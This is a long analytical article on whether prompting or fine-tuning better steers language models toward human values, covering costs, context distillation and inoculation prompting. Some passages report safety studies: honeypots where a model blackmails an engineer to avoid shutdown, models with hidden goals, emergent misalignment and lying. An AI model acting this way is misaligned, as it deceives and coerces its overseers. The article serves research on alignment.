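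$$\gamma^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat p^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+, \hat p^-)}.$$

$W$ is a distance between two distributions of behaviour. The model's original behaviour is $p$, its behaviour with $k$ statements in the prompt is $p_k^+$, and its behaviour if every answer went one way or the other would be $\hat p^+$ or $\hat p^-$.

In a simplified example with single rates, a model gives the conscientious answer 80% of the time without the prompt and 95% with it, so it scores $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$. Its maximum score is 0.20, because its rate can rise by only 20 percentage points. A low index can therefore mean that a model is hard to steer with the prompt or that it already shows the prompted behaviour.

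Miehling and colleagues found that many models started out skewed toward one side of a trait, and that many were easier to steer in one direction than in the other. More sophisticated models tended to be easier to steer, so results from 2024 probably understate what a prompt can do with a current model. Miehling and colleagues also say that fine-tuning generally changes behaviour more than prompting does, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it.

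### What the successful cases have in common

No study varied the following features one at a time, so their importance is an inference from a handful of experiments.

In most cases where fine-tuning did well, the target went against the model's default behaviour. Models followed rules that people would bend, chose one patient where people would flip a coin, and seldom expressed traditional or survival values. When the target matched the default, as with self-expression values, ten examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as SFT and DPO on the larger model. Secular-rational values fit this pattern less well, because models also tend to express them by default but the ten examples hardly strengthened them.

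Many of the targets also had a fixed answer format. When the training answer is "Yes" or "Patient B", nearly all of the loss comes from the decision. In a 300-word answer about a memorial dinner, only a few words may determine the recommendation, and most of the loss comes from tone and phrasing. A few hundred short decisions may therefore teach a judgement better than the same number of long answers, although GPT-4o's results with bare answers show that a short format isn't always enough.

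The training data also contained details that no short instruction conveyed. "Be flexible" doesn't tell a model that most people would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area but not 15 miles outside it. A prompt could supply such details through examples. This failed with the kidney decisions, but those prompts gave only people's choices, and adding their explanations might work better. All 303 explanations for the flour scenario total about 5,500 words, which easily fits in a modern context window. Putting them in the prompt and testing the model on the other nine scenarios would compare prompting with fine-tuning much more fairly than any of these studies did.

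## What does each approach cost?

Steering a model toward human values has five costs: collecting examples, training, searching for a good prompt, answering each query, and redoing the work when the model or the values change. Fine-tuning usually costs more upfront, while a prompt adds a little to the cost of every query. Collecting examples is often the largest cost, and the training run is one of the smallest.

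### Few examples show the right combination

Data for one value may be easy to find, but there are a great many combinations of values. The number of ways to choose four of Schwartz's ten is

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7}{4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 210,$$

and there are 1,013 combinations of two or more. No dataset covers them evenly. When Jiang and colleagues filtered FULCRA for examples that showed at least three of four target values, they found about 1,500 for Confucianism and fewer than 50 for the liberal set.

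A likely reason for that difference is that hedonism and stimulation seldom come up in the conversations that FULCRA labels. Conflict between values can't explain it, because both sets consist of neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Rare values sharply reduce the number of examples that show several values together. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and each of four values appears in 20% of them, independently of the others. Then 272 examples show at least three of the values, and only 16 show all four. If two of the values appear in just 2% of the examples, only 17 examples show at least three.

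Survey ratings like those in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* partly avoid this problem, because each statement expresses only one value. To target four values, a developer could change the ratings for all four groups of statements, so no single example would have to show all four. But this kind of training worked much better for lowering a value than for raising one, and the study trained a separate LoRA adapter (the set of added matrices) for each value rather than one adapter for several values.

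The obstacle to having a separate adapter for each of the 210 combinations of four values is finding the data to train them. Storing them would take little space. At rank 16, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B holds 42 million parameters, or about 84 megabytes at two bytes each, so all 210 would fit in 18 gigabytes.

### Writing examples and checking them

Papers rarely report how long their examples took to write, so any cost figure for human-written data is a rough estimate. Jiang and colleagues paid the people who scored answers in their human study $30 an hour. If writers earned the same rate and took 20 minutes to write a good answer about values, each answer would cost $10. Eight demonstrations would then cost $80, and 1,500 training examples would cost $15,000.

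Synthetic data has made writing the answers almost free. Using GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model, to draft the 1,500 answers with the eight demonstrations in its prompt would cost about $11 at OpenAI's list prices in late September 2026. This assumes that the demonstrations take 2,000 tokens in total, each question 100 and each answer 300.

Somebody still has to check the drafts. Checking 1,500 answers at two minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $1,500, over a hundred times the cost of generating them. A developer could check only a sample or use an LLM judge, but then nobody has confirmed that most of the examples express the intended values. Jiang and colleagues edited all eight of their demonstrations by hand, but doing that for 1,500 would be much less practical.

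### Training can cost less than searching for a prompt

Providers that charge for training by the token multiply the number of tokens in the dataset by the number of epochs, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*. Three epochs on 1,500 examples of 400 tokens each come to 1.8 million tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* for September 2026 lists training rates of $8 per million tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo and $25 for GPT-4.1, so the run would cost $14.40 and $45 respectively.

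A handwritten prompt needs no comparable run, but an automatic search can be expensive. PICACO uses very little data: 50 questions without answers and eight demonstrations. It makes up for this with a huge number of generated responses. Jiang and colleagues give the maximum number as

$$T N M_1 (2 n M_2 + 1) + N M_2 (n + 1).$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds (10), $N$ the number of questions (50), $M_1$ the number of good answers kept for each question (10), $M_2$ the number of new instructions per round (15), and $n$ the number of samples used to estimate how likely an instruction makes a given answer (10). $M_2$ is also the number of baseline answers the model gives to each question without an instruction.

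The first term covers the rounds of the search:

$$10 \cdot 50 \cdot 10 \cdot (2 \cdot 10 \cdot 15 + 1) = 5{,}000 \cdot 301 = 1{,}505{,}000.$$

The second covers the baseline answers, which the program generates only once:

$$50 \cdot 15 \cdot 11 = 8{,}250.$$

The total is 1,513,250 responses. Almost all of them are used to estimate probabilities, because each round tests 30 instructions (15 new and 15 old) against ten saved answers to each of 50 questions, with ten samples each time.

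Jiang and colleagues estimate that this costs about $250 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is plausible for short answers. At $1.50 per million output tokens, 1.5 million answers of 100 tokens cost $227, and the prompts add somewhat more. With 300-token answers, the output alone would cost $227 on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, and about $4,500 on GPT-6 Sol. Batch processing is slower but halves both figures.

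The search could probably be done with far fewer responses. The formula includes ten new samples for every saved answer, but reusing the same ten for all ten saved answers to a question would reduce the total to about 156,000 responses. Simpler searches need even fewer. OPRO, which came close to PICACO's scores, tried 15 new instructions in each of ten rounds on the same 50 questions, which is 7,500 responses with one answer per question.

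Jiang and colleagues write that PICACO "remains substantially cheaper than data collection plus fine-tuning". That is true if somebody has to write or check the training data. But if a developer already has 1,500 suitable examples, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on them costs a small fraction of the search's $250 cost.

### When does training pay for itself?

Fine-tuning can recover its higher initial cost if it makes each query cheaper, because the prompt no longer has to contain the demonstrations. The break-even number of queries is the extra fixed cost of training divided by the saving per query:

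$$Q^* = \frac{F_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{prompt}} - c_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

$F$ is everything spent before the first query, and $c$ is the cost of one query. Let $L$ be the number of tokens the prompt adds, $m$ the length of the question and $a$ the length of the answer. If a token costs $k$ in the added prompt, $u$ in the question and $w$ in the answer, the costs per query are

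$$c_{\text{prompt}} = Lk + mu + aw, \qquad c_{\text{tuned}} = mu' + aw',$$

where $u'$ and $w'$ are the prices for the tuned model. If the tuned model costs as much per token as the original, the saving is simply $Lk$, the price of the added prompt. If it costs more, the saving can be negative, and then training never pays for itself.

Prompt caching lowers $k$. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another query begins with exactly the same text. Cached tokens cost half the usual input price on GPT-4o, a quarter on GPT-4.1 and a tenth on the GPT-6 models. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, which gives prices for late November 2026, lists them at a twentieth on the Gemini 4 models.

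Writing a prompt to the cache also costs 1.25 times the input price with the GPT-6 models. The discount makes up for this by the second query, since one write and one read together cost 1.35 times the price of a single uncached prompt, while sending the prompt twice without the cache costs 2 times. But caches expire, so an application with little traffic may have to pay for many writes.

This example uses the eight conversations about tradition as a 2,000-token prompt, with 100-token questions and 300-token answers. Generating 1,500 examples, checking them and training GPT-4.1 on them costs about $1,556 under the assumptions above. The eight handwritten demonstrations cost $80, so the extra fixed cost of fine-tuning is roughly $1,500. The table uses this figure for every model because differences in training price hardly affect it. The middle columns give the cost of 1,000 queries.

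| Model | Prompt, uncached | Prompt, cached | Fine-tuned | Break-even, uncached | Break-even, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | $1.50 | No cached price | $2.10 | Never | – |
| GPT-4.1 | $6.60 | $3.60 | $3.90 | 556,000 queries | Never |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, global service | $5.85 | $3.15 | $2.85 | 500,000 queries | 5 million queries |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, regional service | $6.44 | $3.47 | $4.70 | 866,000 queries | Never |

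The surcharge for tuned models often affects cost more than the length of the prompt does. OpenAI charges 50% more for tuned GPT-4.1 than for the original. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, tuning multiplies the input price by six and the output price by four, so it would be cheaper to paste in all eight conversations every time, even without a cache. Google charges nothing extra for tuned models in its global service, but 50% extra when the customer wants processing kept in a particular region.

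The surcharge also determines how long a prompt can be before it costs more per query than a tuned model:

$$L^* = \frac{m(u'-u) + a(w'-w)}{k}.$$

On GPT-4.1, the surcharge in this example is $1.30 per 1,000 queries, so the prompt limit is 650 tokens without caching and 2,600 with it. On regional Gemini 3.5 Flash, the limit is 950 tokens without caching and 9,500 with it. A cached prompt of 9,500 tokens can fit all 303 explanations for the flour scenario.

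These break-even points depend heavily on the fixed cost. Training GPT-4.1 on the same eight conversations for three epochs costs about 15 cents and breaks even after 56 uncached queries. The saving only matters if the tuned model answers as well as the prompted one, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for best results.

Prompting costs more in long conversations because the application resends the demonstrations with every turn, so a five-turn conversation counts as five queries. PICACO's random choice of demonstrations would also interfere with caching, because the prompts usually differ from the first demonstration onward, and only the instruction before it can come from the cache. An operator can get the caching discount by keeping the demonstrations in a fixed order and putting the user's question last.

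The calculation is different for someone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. There is no price per token, so the relevant quantity is computation. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads, and ordinary training performs about six. If $D$ is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, the size of the model cancels out:

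$$Q^* \approx \frac{6D}{2L} = \frac{3D}{L}.$$

Training on 1.8 million tokens takes as much computation as processing an uncached 2,000-token prompt 2,700 times, so fine-tuning breaks even on computation after 2,700 queries. LoRA needs somewhat less computation than full fine-tuning, which lowers that number, while caching the prompt raises it much more. Checking the examples costs $1,500 on any hardware, so fine-tuning will usually take many more queries to break even financially.

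### When the model or the values change

A developer may have to repeat the initial setup when the values change. Editing the prompt and testing it again takes the least work. Jiang and colleagues suggest that PICACO could add a value by starting from the old instruction and running a few more rounds with new demonstrations from the user. They have not tested this, and it would be harder during a live conversation because users can't stop to write demonstrations and the search would delay the answer. For that case, they propose collecting instructions in advance and starting from the closest match.

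Adding a value to a fine-tuned model requires new examples and another training run. If the developer only wants to change the balance between existing values, for example by giving tradition less weight, they may also have to revise the old examples.

Model changes are harder to avoid because providers retire their models. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that on January 14, 2027, it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and every fine-tuned version of these models. An existing customer who tuned GPT-4.1 in early December would have about 40 days to use the tuned model. To reach the break-even point of 556,000 uncached queries in that time, the customer would have to run almost 14,000 queries a day.

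The recommended replacement for these models is GPT-6 Luna. With the 2,000-token prompt and answers of the same length, it costs 36 cents per 1,000 queries without caching and 18 cents with it, while fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3.90. Reasoning tokens could make Luna cost more, since providers charge for them as output. Still, prices can fall so far between generations that moving the prompt to a new model saves more than fine-tuning the old one.

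Google's customers have had similar trouble. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer ran a production service on a tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down on June 17, 2026. Google didn't yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model, so the developer couldn't repeat the tuning on one. Google's documentation now shows how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash.

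A prompt can be used on a new model the same day, but it may not work as well there. PICACO produced a paragraph for one model and a five-step checklist for another, so changing models may require searching for a new prompt. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Both methods require this testing, but fine-tuning also requires training the new model first.

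### Who still offers fine-tuning

Access to fine-tuning has become a bigger obstacle than price for OpenAI's customers. On May 7, 2026, the company closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the last possible day will be available for eight days. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for any GPT-6 model.

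Google still offers supervised fine-tuning of Gemini. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that businesses could also fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Providers often don't offer fine-tuning for their newest models, so a developer should check which versions are available before collecting data.

Developers have the most freedom with open-weight models. They can train all the weights or use LoRA, choose the learning rate and the number of epochs, and save a copy after every epoch. If they download the model, they can also measure its perplexity on the training examples and inspect its activations, as in many of the experiments on overfitting. Developers without suitable hardware can rent it or use a managed service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes one for models such as Llama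 3.1, and says that LoRA costs less and needs less data than full fine-tuning, but that full fine-tuning may produce higher quality.

No provider can retire a model that a developer has downloaded, so the developer can recover the cost of training it over years instead of weeks. But the developer has to pay for hardware even when nobody is using it. At 1,000 queries a day, the prompted version of Gemini 3.5 Flash costs about $3 to $6 a day, depending on caching, and it is hard to rent a machine around the clock for that little. An organisation that already runs an open-weight model doesn't have this extra expense, and pays no surcharge for using the tuned version.

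## Can a prompt be used to make the training data?

A developer who has a good prompt but few examples can use the prompt to make more. In context distillation, a model answers many questions with the prompt in place, and the developer then trains it on those questions and answers without the prompt. If the training works, the model behaves without the prompt much as it did with it.

For respect for tradition, the steps would be:

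1. Write a specification. This could be the eight conversations, or a page on what respect for tradition involves and when other concerns outweigh it.
2. Have a model draft several thousand questions on which tradition might bear, from funerals to school holidays.
3. Put the specification in the prompt and sample an answer to each question.
4. Discard the answers that don't fit the specification, using a person or an LLM judge.
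5. Delete the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tune on the plain questions and answers.

Deleting the specification in the last step moves the value into the weights. If the specification stayed in the training examples, the model would mostly learn to do what it already does when it sees the specification. Neither of Jiang and colleagues' SFT variants used this procedure, since one kept URIAL's instructions in the training examples and the other rephrased existing answers.

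Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of 14 conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt itself on many, but not all, of their evaluations. The prompt improved results on questions about harm, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant resisting a harmful request. Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the method in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). In one experiment, they had a model add eight-digit numbers step by step, then trained it to give the sum directly from a shorter instruction.

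### What the trained model inherits

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training and $e$ the specification. For a question $x$, the average loss on answers sampled with the specification is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(y \mid e, x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = D\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid e, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right) + H,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken here over whole answers, and $H$ is the entropy of the prompted model's answers, which training can't change. The loss is lowest when $D$ is zero. The model then gives every answer the same probability without the specification as it did with it.

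Without filtering, even perfect training therefore only reproduces the prompted model, including its mistakes. If a model with the eight conversations in its prompt still ignores custom when a town council asks about moving an old market, the model trained on its answers will learn to ignore custom too.

Filtering helps, but how much it helps depends on the judge. Suppose that 70% of the prompted answers reflect the value, and the judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. It keeps 69% of all answers, and 91% of those are good. Now suppose that on unfamiliar questions, such as the one about the market, only 10% of the answers are good. The same judge then keeps 27% of them, and two-thirds of those are bad. Filtering is therefore least reliable on the questions where the prompted model is weakest, and it also removes most of the answers to those questions.

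In the strict sense, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses, the same model writes the answers and learns from them. Several recent projects have a different model write the answers, so the trained model can learn to do things it couldn't do with the prompt alone, but it also picks up the other model's mistakes.

### Sixty-six values, 5,000 examples each

Context distillation solves the shortage of examples. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, wanted to train models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. These values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or acknowledging uncertainty, are narrower than Schwartz's.

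The researchers first looked for examples in six public preference datasets. After labelling 334,610 pairs of answers, they could assemble 4,000 pairs each for only 49 of the 66 values, whereas generating examples gave them 5,000 for each value. For each value, Qwen-3.6-27B listed 100 subjects where the value might matter and wrote realistic questions about them. It then answered the questions, with a short specification in its system prompt that made the value its highest priority. After filtering the examples, the researchers trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for one epoch, or about 313 updates per value.

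The training consistently moved models toward the intended value. But a specification that puts one value above everything else suits an experiment better than a product. If the value were tradition, the model might recommend a folk remedy over medicine because its specification ranked tradition above health.

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens to the other values. They wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions, and had an LLM judge score how far each model's actions supported each value. If the score for value $v_2$ was $a$ before training on value $v_1$ and $a'$ afterward, the effect is

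$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.2, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives −0.2.

They then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity of two values' written descriptions was almost useless for this, with a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effect. Comparing the model's activations worked better. For each value, the researchers ran the model on answers that support it and answers that oppose it, and took the difference between the average activations. The similarity of two values' differences had a correlation of 0.45 with the effect. No similarity measure could have done better than 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

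So two values can sound alike without changing together, and a developer can't find the side effects of training on tradition by reading definitions. A correlation of 0.45 is too weak to replace testing, but it can help decide which values to test first. Training on a good value can also have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and more often wrong.

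The same measure also helps predict how well a model keeps to a combination of values. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-3-8B on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that went against the set into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values on the next turn. Models returned more often when the values in their set had more similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions again had no clear relationship with the result.

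None of these experiments compares a trained model with one that simply has the specification in its prompt. They show that synthetic examples can teach a value, but not how much of the prompt's effect a model retains after training.

### A character from ten sentences

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compare training with prompting in *Open Character Training*. They described each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a deliberately malicious assistant, in about ten handwritten first-person sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They then trained three instruct models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on each character.

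The first stage uses DPO. For each question, the preferred answer comes from GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model with the description in its system prompt, and the rejected answer comes from the model in training, which answers without the description. SFT lacks this contrast. The questions come from LIMA and from a new set, for which the researchers wrote a few questions for each sentence of the description and had another model write more like them. This stage uses about 6 million tokens per character.

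In the second stage, the newly trained model responds to ten prompts about its character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. One epoch of SFT uses these 12,000 transcripts, which total about 8 million tokens. The descriptions don't appear in the training examples at either stage, though the conversations between copies keep a short system prompt that explains the situation.

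The second stage made the character more consistent. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its usual style, then used the prompt "Tell me more" to have the trained model continue. A classifier predicted the intended character from the second answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's score rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after both, where 1 is perfect.

An LLM judge also compared the trained models with the original models, which were given the description as a prompt. It rated the trained version more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 57% for Gemma 3 4B. These figures probably overstate the benefit of training. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred answers in the training data, so it may have favoured its own style. The trained models had also learned from a larger model, while the prompted ones had to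 rely on their own abilities. A fairer test would have used a different judge and included GLM with the prompt.

The malicious assistant is an example of how errors pass from one model to the other. Its description specifies advice that seems plausible but is misleading, so GLM gave subtly wrong answers to many of LIMA's ordinary questions. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

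| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| Loving character | 45.4% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Malicious character | 34.1% | 41.9% | 53.9% |

The model learned to get these tests wrong without being trained on them. The errors were deliberate here, but SFT and DPO would teach accidental ones the same way. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the other characters hardly affected ability. That is true for Llama, but on Qwen even the loving character lost 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

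### Better answers instead of more

The most striking results with small datasets come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and used an LLM judge to keep only those in which Claude resisted the temptation. For other versions of the dataset, they added instructions to the system prompt when sampling the answers, then removed those instructions before training. The best instructions were to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people.

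| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, no added instructions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, best instructions | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, best instructions, more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | Not reported | 19% |

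Claude resisted the temptation in every transcript that passed the filter, but training on the first dataset barely helped. The answers sampled with instructions were more likely to discuss why the tempting action was wrong. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered with a preference model instead of the LLM judge, the results were even worse. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

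The advice dataset is the most relevant to someone with few examples. In it, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, as with the memorial dinner. The dataset has 3 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 conversations if the published example is typical in length. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though advising a user is quite unlike acting in a honeypot. It also gave the best overall results on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, where training on scenarios like the honeypots had helped less.

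To make the training data, Claude turned sections of the constitution into scenarios, wrote a user's question for each, and revised the question to sound more natural. It then answered with part of the constitution in its system prompt. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without this final rewrite, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Revising the question made little difference.

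Filtering can only select from answers a model has already written, but rewriting can produce a better one. Someone with an open model can use rewriting too. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a Mistral model answers 2,000 prompts, criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and revises it.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. They may be right, but the rewrite could have improved the advice, tone and judgement as well as the reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also used Claude Sonnet 4, a capable model with extensive earlier training, and a small model may be much worse at improving its own answers. The choice of model mattered even at Anthropic, where researchers generated the data with Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 misbehaved more in honeypots.

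To make the data varied, the researchers also broke each task into categories and subcategories before generating anything, and told Claude to avoid habits such as starting every system prompt with "You are". Without such steps, thousands of synthetic conversations may contain only a few distinct situations, all in the same voice. A narrow dataset can still have broad effects. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about whether its previous answer was true, and the model then admitted to hidden goals in much longer tasks.

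### Documents before examples

A specification can also supply training data other than questions and answers. In 2026, Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed model spec midtraining, which trains a model on synthetic documents about its specification before training it on example answers. According to Liu and colleagues, the aim is for what the model learns from examples of one principle to carry over to the rest of the specification. For tradition, the documents might include essays and stories about an assistant that respects custom. The model would train on the eight conversations afterward, once it has learned about the character they illustrate.

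Kutasov and colleagues tested a similar approach. They generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material lowered the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and a version that emphasised stories reached 19%. None of the material was specifically about blackmail. When they rewrote the documents as questions and answers with the same information, the model remembered the constitution less well and invented more. The advantage of documents was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

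Documents require little human writing but a lot of generated text. At GPT-6 Sol's list price of about $10 per million output tokens, generating 300 million tokens once would cost $3,000, while the 3 million tokens of advice would cost $30. Rewriting the text would add to both costs.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined training on documents with context distillation. They wrote a short constitution for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. It had rules about honesty, harm and cheating on tests, and two arbitrary preferences, for America and for six kinds of cheese. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on its own answers sampled with the constitution in its prompt. Another model filtered the answers and the reasoning behind them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable, with an LLM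 judge giving the scores.

The trained model nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original rarely did. The broader values were harder to teach. The model lied less after the first two stages, but almost as often as the original after the third. Two of the three versions also took harmful actions in honeypots somewhat more often than the original model.

Of those three versions, one gave no reasons for the rules, one said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from America's interests. The reasons made little difference to honesty or misbehaviour. This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion, and with Li, Wichers and colleagues' finding that explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse to break them.

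The conflict is weaker than it looks, because Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once and made many of their comparisons after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Their reasons were also peculiar. One was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, which is a poor guide to most situations where someone might get hurt. A reason probably helps most when it shows how a rule applies to a new case. For a question about a funeral, such a reason might be "the dinner is how this family remembers her."

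### Leaving a prompt in during training

Context distillation removes the prompt before training. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training to keep the model from learning something unwanted in the examples, then removes it when the model is used.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits when trained on these answers. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it afterward, the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. When they used a prompt about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

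This may be because the SFT update pushes improbable tokens hardest. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under the default prompt and 0.95 under the prompt about Spanish. The push is 0.99 under the default prompt but only 0.05 under the prompt about Spanish. Training with the Spanish prompt therefore changes the weights little for the Spanish, but the model still learns to use capital letters because the prompt doesn't make them more likely.

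The method also works on broader traits. GPT-4.1 trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example of insecure code still learned to write such code but showed far less emergent misalignment. The same prompt worked on a dataset of unusual tastes in art and music, which had also caused some misalignment. For the insecure code, a more specific prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

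This could help someone whose examples of tradition all come from people with strict views on gender roles. A system prompt that states those views during training might keep the model from adopting them along with the respect for custom. However, the prompt has to bring out the unwanted trait before training, and several prompts tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) failed to do so, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The prompt may also suppress useful traits. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn the capital letters less well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait and gives the clean examples other prompts, which preserves more of the desired traits.

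Kutasov and colleagues applied the same principle in reverse by putting a system prompt that told Claude to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before well-behaved answers. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour more. A good answer is improbable after such a prompt, so training has to change the model more to produce one, and evidently much of that change carried over to ordinary prompts. This carryover isn't guaranteed. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' experiments, habits trained under a system prompt far from the model's default character tended to appear only under that prompt.

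Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place for certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write insecure code" brought back broad misalignment in an inoculated model, a result they call mysterious. The prompt had never appeared in training and mentions nothing harmful beyond insecure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, in a related method that uses an invented word as the cue, even a prompt negating the cue often brought the behaviour back, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. A model that learned strict gender roles under an inoculation prompt might therefore express them again when an operator tells it not to, so the operator should test that instruction before relying on it.

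## Which lasts longer, a prompted value or a trained one?

Most of the experiments so far scored only a model's first answer or two. In use, a value also has to last through long conversations, users who argue against it, the removal of the prompt, and later training. No published study appears to compare a prompted model with one fine-tuned on a small dataset under any of these conditions. The evidence on prompting and training therefore comes from separate experiments, and many of the training experiments used far more than a few thousand examples.

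### Long conversations

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models rules such as "All responses must be snarky" and had an LLM judge check every answer over 50 turns. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules to follow | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
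| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, so the models could still follow instructions late in a conversation. Accuracy then usually fell faster than it had the first time.

*ComplexIF* (2026) found no such decline in conversations of 4 to 10 user turns. The shorter conversations may explain the difference, since a fall of 26% over 50 turns averages about half a point per turn. The models and instructions also differed.

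Both benchmarks test whether answers obey checkable rules, but a prompted value seems to fade too. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted two models, in the first turn only, to answer as somebody who strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence, and then asked 100 questions in random order. The answers drifted gradually toward neutral under both prompts, slightly faster for rejection. An operator's system prompt is similar because it also appears once, at the start of a growing text.

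A common explanation is that the model gives the prompt less attention as the conversation grows. The eight conversations about tradition take up 2,000 tokens. They make up a third of the text after ten exchanges of 400 tokens each, and 9% after 50. Attention isn't proportional to length, so these shares are only a rough guide.

Repeating the prompt during a conversation can slow a model's drift away from it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in conversations of 28 turns. LLM judges rated the student's symptoms at intervals using a clinical questionnaire. Repeating the full persona description three times reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Intervening only after signs of drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed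 schedule.

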